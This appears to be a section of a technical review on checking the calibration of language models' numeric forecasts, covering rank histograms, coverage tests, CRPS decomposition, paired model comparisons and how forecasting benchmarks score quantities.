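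Three groups of meteorologists independently proposed the rank histogram in 1996 and 1997. If a model gives nine answers to each question, the histogram counts how often the true value falls at each rank among the sorted answers, from rank 1 (below all nine) to rank 10 (above all nine). If the answers and the true value come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. Answers that are too close together leave the true value outside them too often, which makes the histogram U-shaped. Answers that are too spread out produce a hump in the middle, and answers that are too low put the true value in the high ranks too often. The table gives the expected results when the true distribution is a bell curve.

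| Forecast | True value below all nine answers | Above all nine | Inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Half the true standard deviation | 24% | 24% | 59% |
| Double the true standard deviation | 2% | 2% | 99.9% |
| One standard deviation too low | 2% | 34% | 74% |

With 200 questions, each rank should get about 20 outcomes, though counts from 12 to 28 are unremarkable. Language models often repeat round numbers, so the true value may equal several answers, in which case its rank among them has to be chosen at random. If the model states a distribution, the equivalent check is whether the predicted cumulative probabilities at the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions.

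According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram, and a U shape doesn't always mean too little spread. Suppose a model's forecasts are too low by one standard deviation on half the questions and too high by the same amount on the other half. Each end of the histogram then gets about 18% of outcomes, so the forecasts look too narrow even though their spread is right.

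### Coverage on 200 questions

Suppose a model states 90% ranges for 200 questions, and 160 of them contain the true value. The coverage is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

so the long-run coverage is probably between 74% and 86%. A calibrated model would average 180 hits, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and would get 160 or fewer about once in 60,000 such tests. The developer can conclude that the ranges are miscalibrated on questions like these.

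This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of four that always succeed or fail together, such as four questions about one inflation report, the effective sample size is only 50, and the standard error doubles to 5.7 points.

Coverage alone doesn't show what is wrong with the ranges. If 20 of the 40 misses are above the range and 20 below, the ranges are probably too narrow, and for bell curves with the right centre, making them 28% wider would fix them. If 35 are above and 5 below, the ranges are mostly too low. Ranges can be too low or too high even when coverage is perfect, so *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a time-series model, reports coverage for each quantile as well as for each range. For example, if 1% of outcomes fall below the stated 5% quantile and 91% fall below the stated 95% quantile, the range between them contains exactly 90%.

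Testing several confidence levels also helps, because a single level could not have revealed Epstein and colleagues' finding that coverage stayed flat across levels. Evaluators also need to read coverage alongside interval width or the interval score. On *QuantSightBench*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage (74.6% and 75.3%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

### Splitting the CRPS

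An average CRPS mixes calibration with how well the forecasts tell one question from another. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, compare several ways of separating them, all of the form

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the CRPS of a forecast that gives the distribution of all outcomes in the test for every question. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the model's forecasts would lower their CRPS. Discrimination is how far the CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts is below the uncertainty. Weather forecasters usually call miscalibration reliability and discrimination resolution.

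In the table, each outcome comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of these curves also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The uncertainty is 0.798 throughout.

| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Right centre, half the standard deviation | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 |
| Right width, one unit too low | 0.835 | 0.271 | 0.234 |
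| Same distribution for every question | 0.798 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast that is one unit too low has a worse CRPS than the one that doesn't depend on the question, even though adding 1 to every prediction would make it perfect. No recalibration can improve the forecast that doesn't depend on the question.

For forecasts made of *m* samples, the usual method comes from a paper by Hersbach in 2000. Apart from outcomes outside the samples, which get similar terms, its miscalibration is

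Σ gₖ (k/m − oₖ)²

where *gₖ* is the average gap between the *k*-th lowest sample and the next one, and *oₖ* is approximately how often the outcome is below the middle of that gap. A point above three of nine samples has a predicted cumulative probability of 33%. If outcomes fall below such points 40% of the time, the term is the gap times 0.07². The formula therefore uses much the same information as the rank histogram, but wide gaps count for more.

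Hersbach's method can give a negative discrimination. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with a recalibration that preserves the order of the forecasts, so a question with higher predicted values than another never ends up with lower ones. For rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport with an average CRPS of 0.75, a slightly modified version of Hersbach's formula gives a miscalibration of 0.08, and the order-preserving method gives 0.34. The order-preserving method also fits its recalibration to the outcomes it is tested on, so with few questions even perfect forecasts look somewhat miscalibrated. A developer should compare the two models using the same method and the same questions.

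Splitting the score into parts works best when the questions are all of one kind. Leutbecher warns that using a single long-run distribution for places with different climates creates fictitious skill. Similarly, a model would appear to discriminate well on a mix of percentages and national populations just by knowing that populations are larger. Leutbecher also notes that the CRPS averages across groups but its parts don't. With Hersbach's formula, if forecasts are too high for one kind of program and too low for another, the errors can partly cancel when the developer pools the forecasts.

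### Comparing two models on the same questions

Some questions are much harder than others, which makes average scores noisy. Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can remove most of this noise by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. Leutbecher compared two versions of a weather model on 46 starting dates and found that the differences between their scores varied much less than the scores themselves.

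Suppose two models have average CRPSs of 0.32 and 0.30 on 200 questions, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives the difference of 0.02 a standard error of 0.04, so it could easily be chance. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.126, and the paired test gives

t = 0.02 / (0.126 / √200) = 2.2

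which is significant at the usual 5% level. When a few large differences dominate, resampling is safer than this formula. Turtel and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of questions with replacement and kept all five forecasts for a question together, since they share an outcome.

Coverage also needs a paired test. Suppose the earlier model had 150 hits and the new one has 160. If 14 questions changed from a miss to a hit and 4 from a hit to a miss, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If 40 changed from a miss to a hit and 30 from a hit to a miss, the gain is still 10 hits, but chance could easily produce it.

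These tests measure only the noise from the choice of questions. Another training run with the same loss could give a different result, so a claim about the loss needs several runs with each loss. Turtel and colleagues trained one model for each reward in their main comparison and repeated only the log and Brier rewards, with three runs each.

### Misleading results

Better accuracy is weak evidence that a model's uncertainty has improved. When Park and colleagues trained a model with a squared-error reward, it ranked programs by memory use about as well as a model trained with supervision, but its answers had almost no spread. They tested whether their own method's accuracy gains could be due to chance, but report no such test for the CRPS.

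Recalibrating after training can hide how poor the original ranges were, as it did in that study. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of energy forecasts, reports results before and after recalibration separately. Before recalibration, the coverage of 80% ranges from two standard tree-based methods was typically 49 and 79 percentage points too low. Recalibrating only the new model makes the comparison unfair, because the same easy step might have fixed the cross-entropy model.

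The number of answers sampled per question can also affect the score. Park and colleagues trained with 12 answers per question and tested with 32. Under the plain estimate of the CRPS, a perfect forecast of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.611 with 12 answers and 0.582 with 32, so a model can seem to improve just by answering more often. The fair estimate removes this difference. The temperature should also be the same as in actual use. Park and colleagues found that accuracy changed little between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, but they did not check spread.

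Good average coverage can conceal failures on hard questions. If ranges contain 99% of outcomes on three-quarters of the questions and 63% on the remaining quarter, the overall coverage is 90%. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) looks for such failures in time series by computing coverage over a moving window of 100 outcomes. In a window of that size, the coverage of even a calibrated model's 90% ranges would typically differ from 90% by about 3 points by chance.

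The groups should be based on something known before the outcome, because grouping by the outcome itself can make a worse forecast look better. Leutbecher describes 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centred on 0. Alice forecasts exactly that distribution, and Bob's forecast is centred on 4. Alice has the better CRPS overall, 0.56 to Bob's 3.53, but on the 10 largest outcomes Bob scores 0.46 and Alice 2.70. QuantSightBench reports lower coverage for larger true values, and part of that drop could come from the grouping, because unexpectedly high outcomes end up in the higher groups. Its comparison by number of searches is safer. Coverage fell from about 86% when models searched once to 65% when they searched five times, probably because they searched more on harder questions.

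### How benchmarks score numeric forecasts

Some benchmarks ignore uncertainty about quantities. According to *LEAP* (2026), the forecasting benchmark FutureX grades numeric answers by squared distance, scaled by the quantity's standard deviation over the past week. A model gets the same score for an answer whether its confidence is low or high. *LEAP* adds a CRPS, which it divides by what appears to be the size of the true value and caps at 1. This makes the score improper. If a quantity is equally likely to be 100 or 400, a model gets the best expected score by giving 100 a probability of 80% instead of 50%, because errors count four times as much when the outcome is 100.

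*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also relies mainly on the error of a single prediction, because most of the language-model methods it tests produce only that. It reports the CRPS as a supplement, computed from 10 samples per forecast. It combines scores across variables with a geometric mean, which prevents large quantities from dominating but lets one nearly perfect score offset a very bad one, since 0.01 and 100 have the same geometric mean as 1 and 1.

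The Context is Key benchmark, which pairs each time series with text, scores forecasts mainly by the CRPS. According to *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), it uses the fair estimate of the CRPS from 25 samples, gives half the weight to the time steps that the text has information about, and penalises forecasts that violate stated limits. But it scores each time step separately, so it doesn't test whether the model captures how the steps vary together. QuantSightBench uses 90% ranges, so it can't detect errors in the shape of the distribution inside them.

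Many forecasting benchmarks test only whether a model can predict if a quantity will pass a threshold. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) show in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this can miss large errors. In forecasts for the simulated strategy game described earlier, the correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality at the longest horizon was +0.45 under the Brier score and −0.42 under the CRPS. The direction still reversed when they computed both scores from the same stated quantiles. More capable models predicted that growth would continue, and their 90% quantiles were far too high when it stopped.

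An example shows why a threshold misses this. Suppose two forecasts are identical except in how they spread a 10% chance of more than 1,000 measles cases. One spreads it evenly from 1,000 to 2,000, and the other from 1,000 to a million. If there are 200 cases, both have a Brier score of 0.01 on whether cases exceed 1,000, but the second forecast's CRPS is about 3,300 higher. The CRPS in raw units also gives very large errors most of the weight, so the size of the reversal may depend partly on scale. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score for the whole distribution alongside threshold scores. None of these benchmarks uses the log score for quantities, so they can't show whether a distance-sensitive reward has made a model worse at assigning probability to the exact value.
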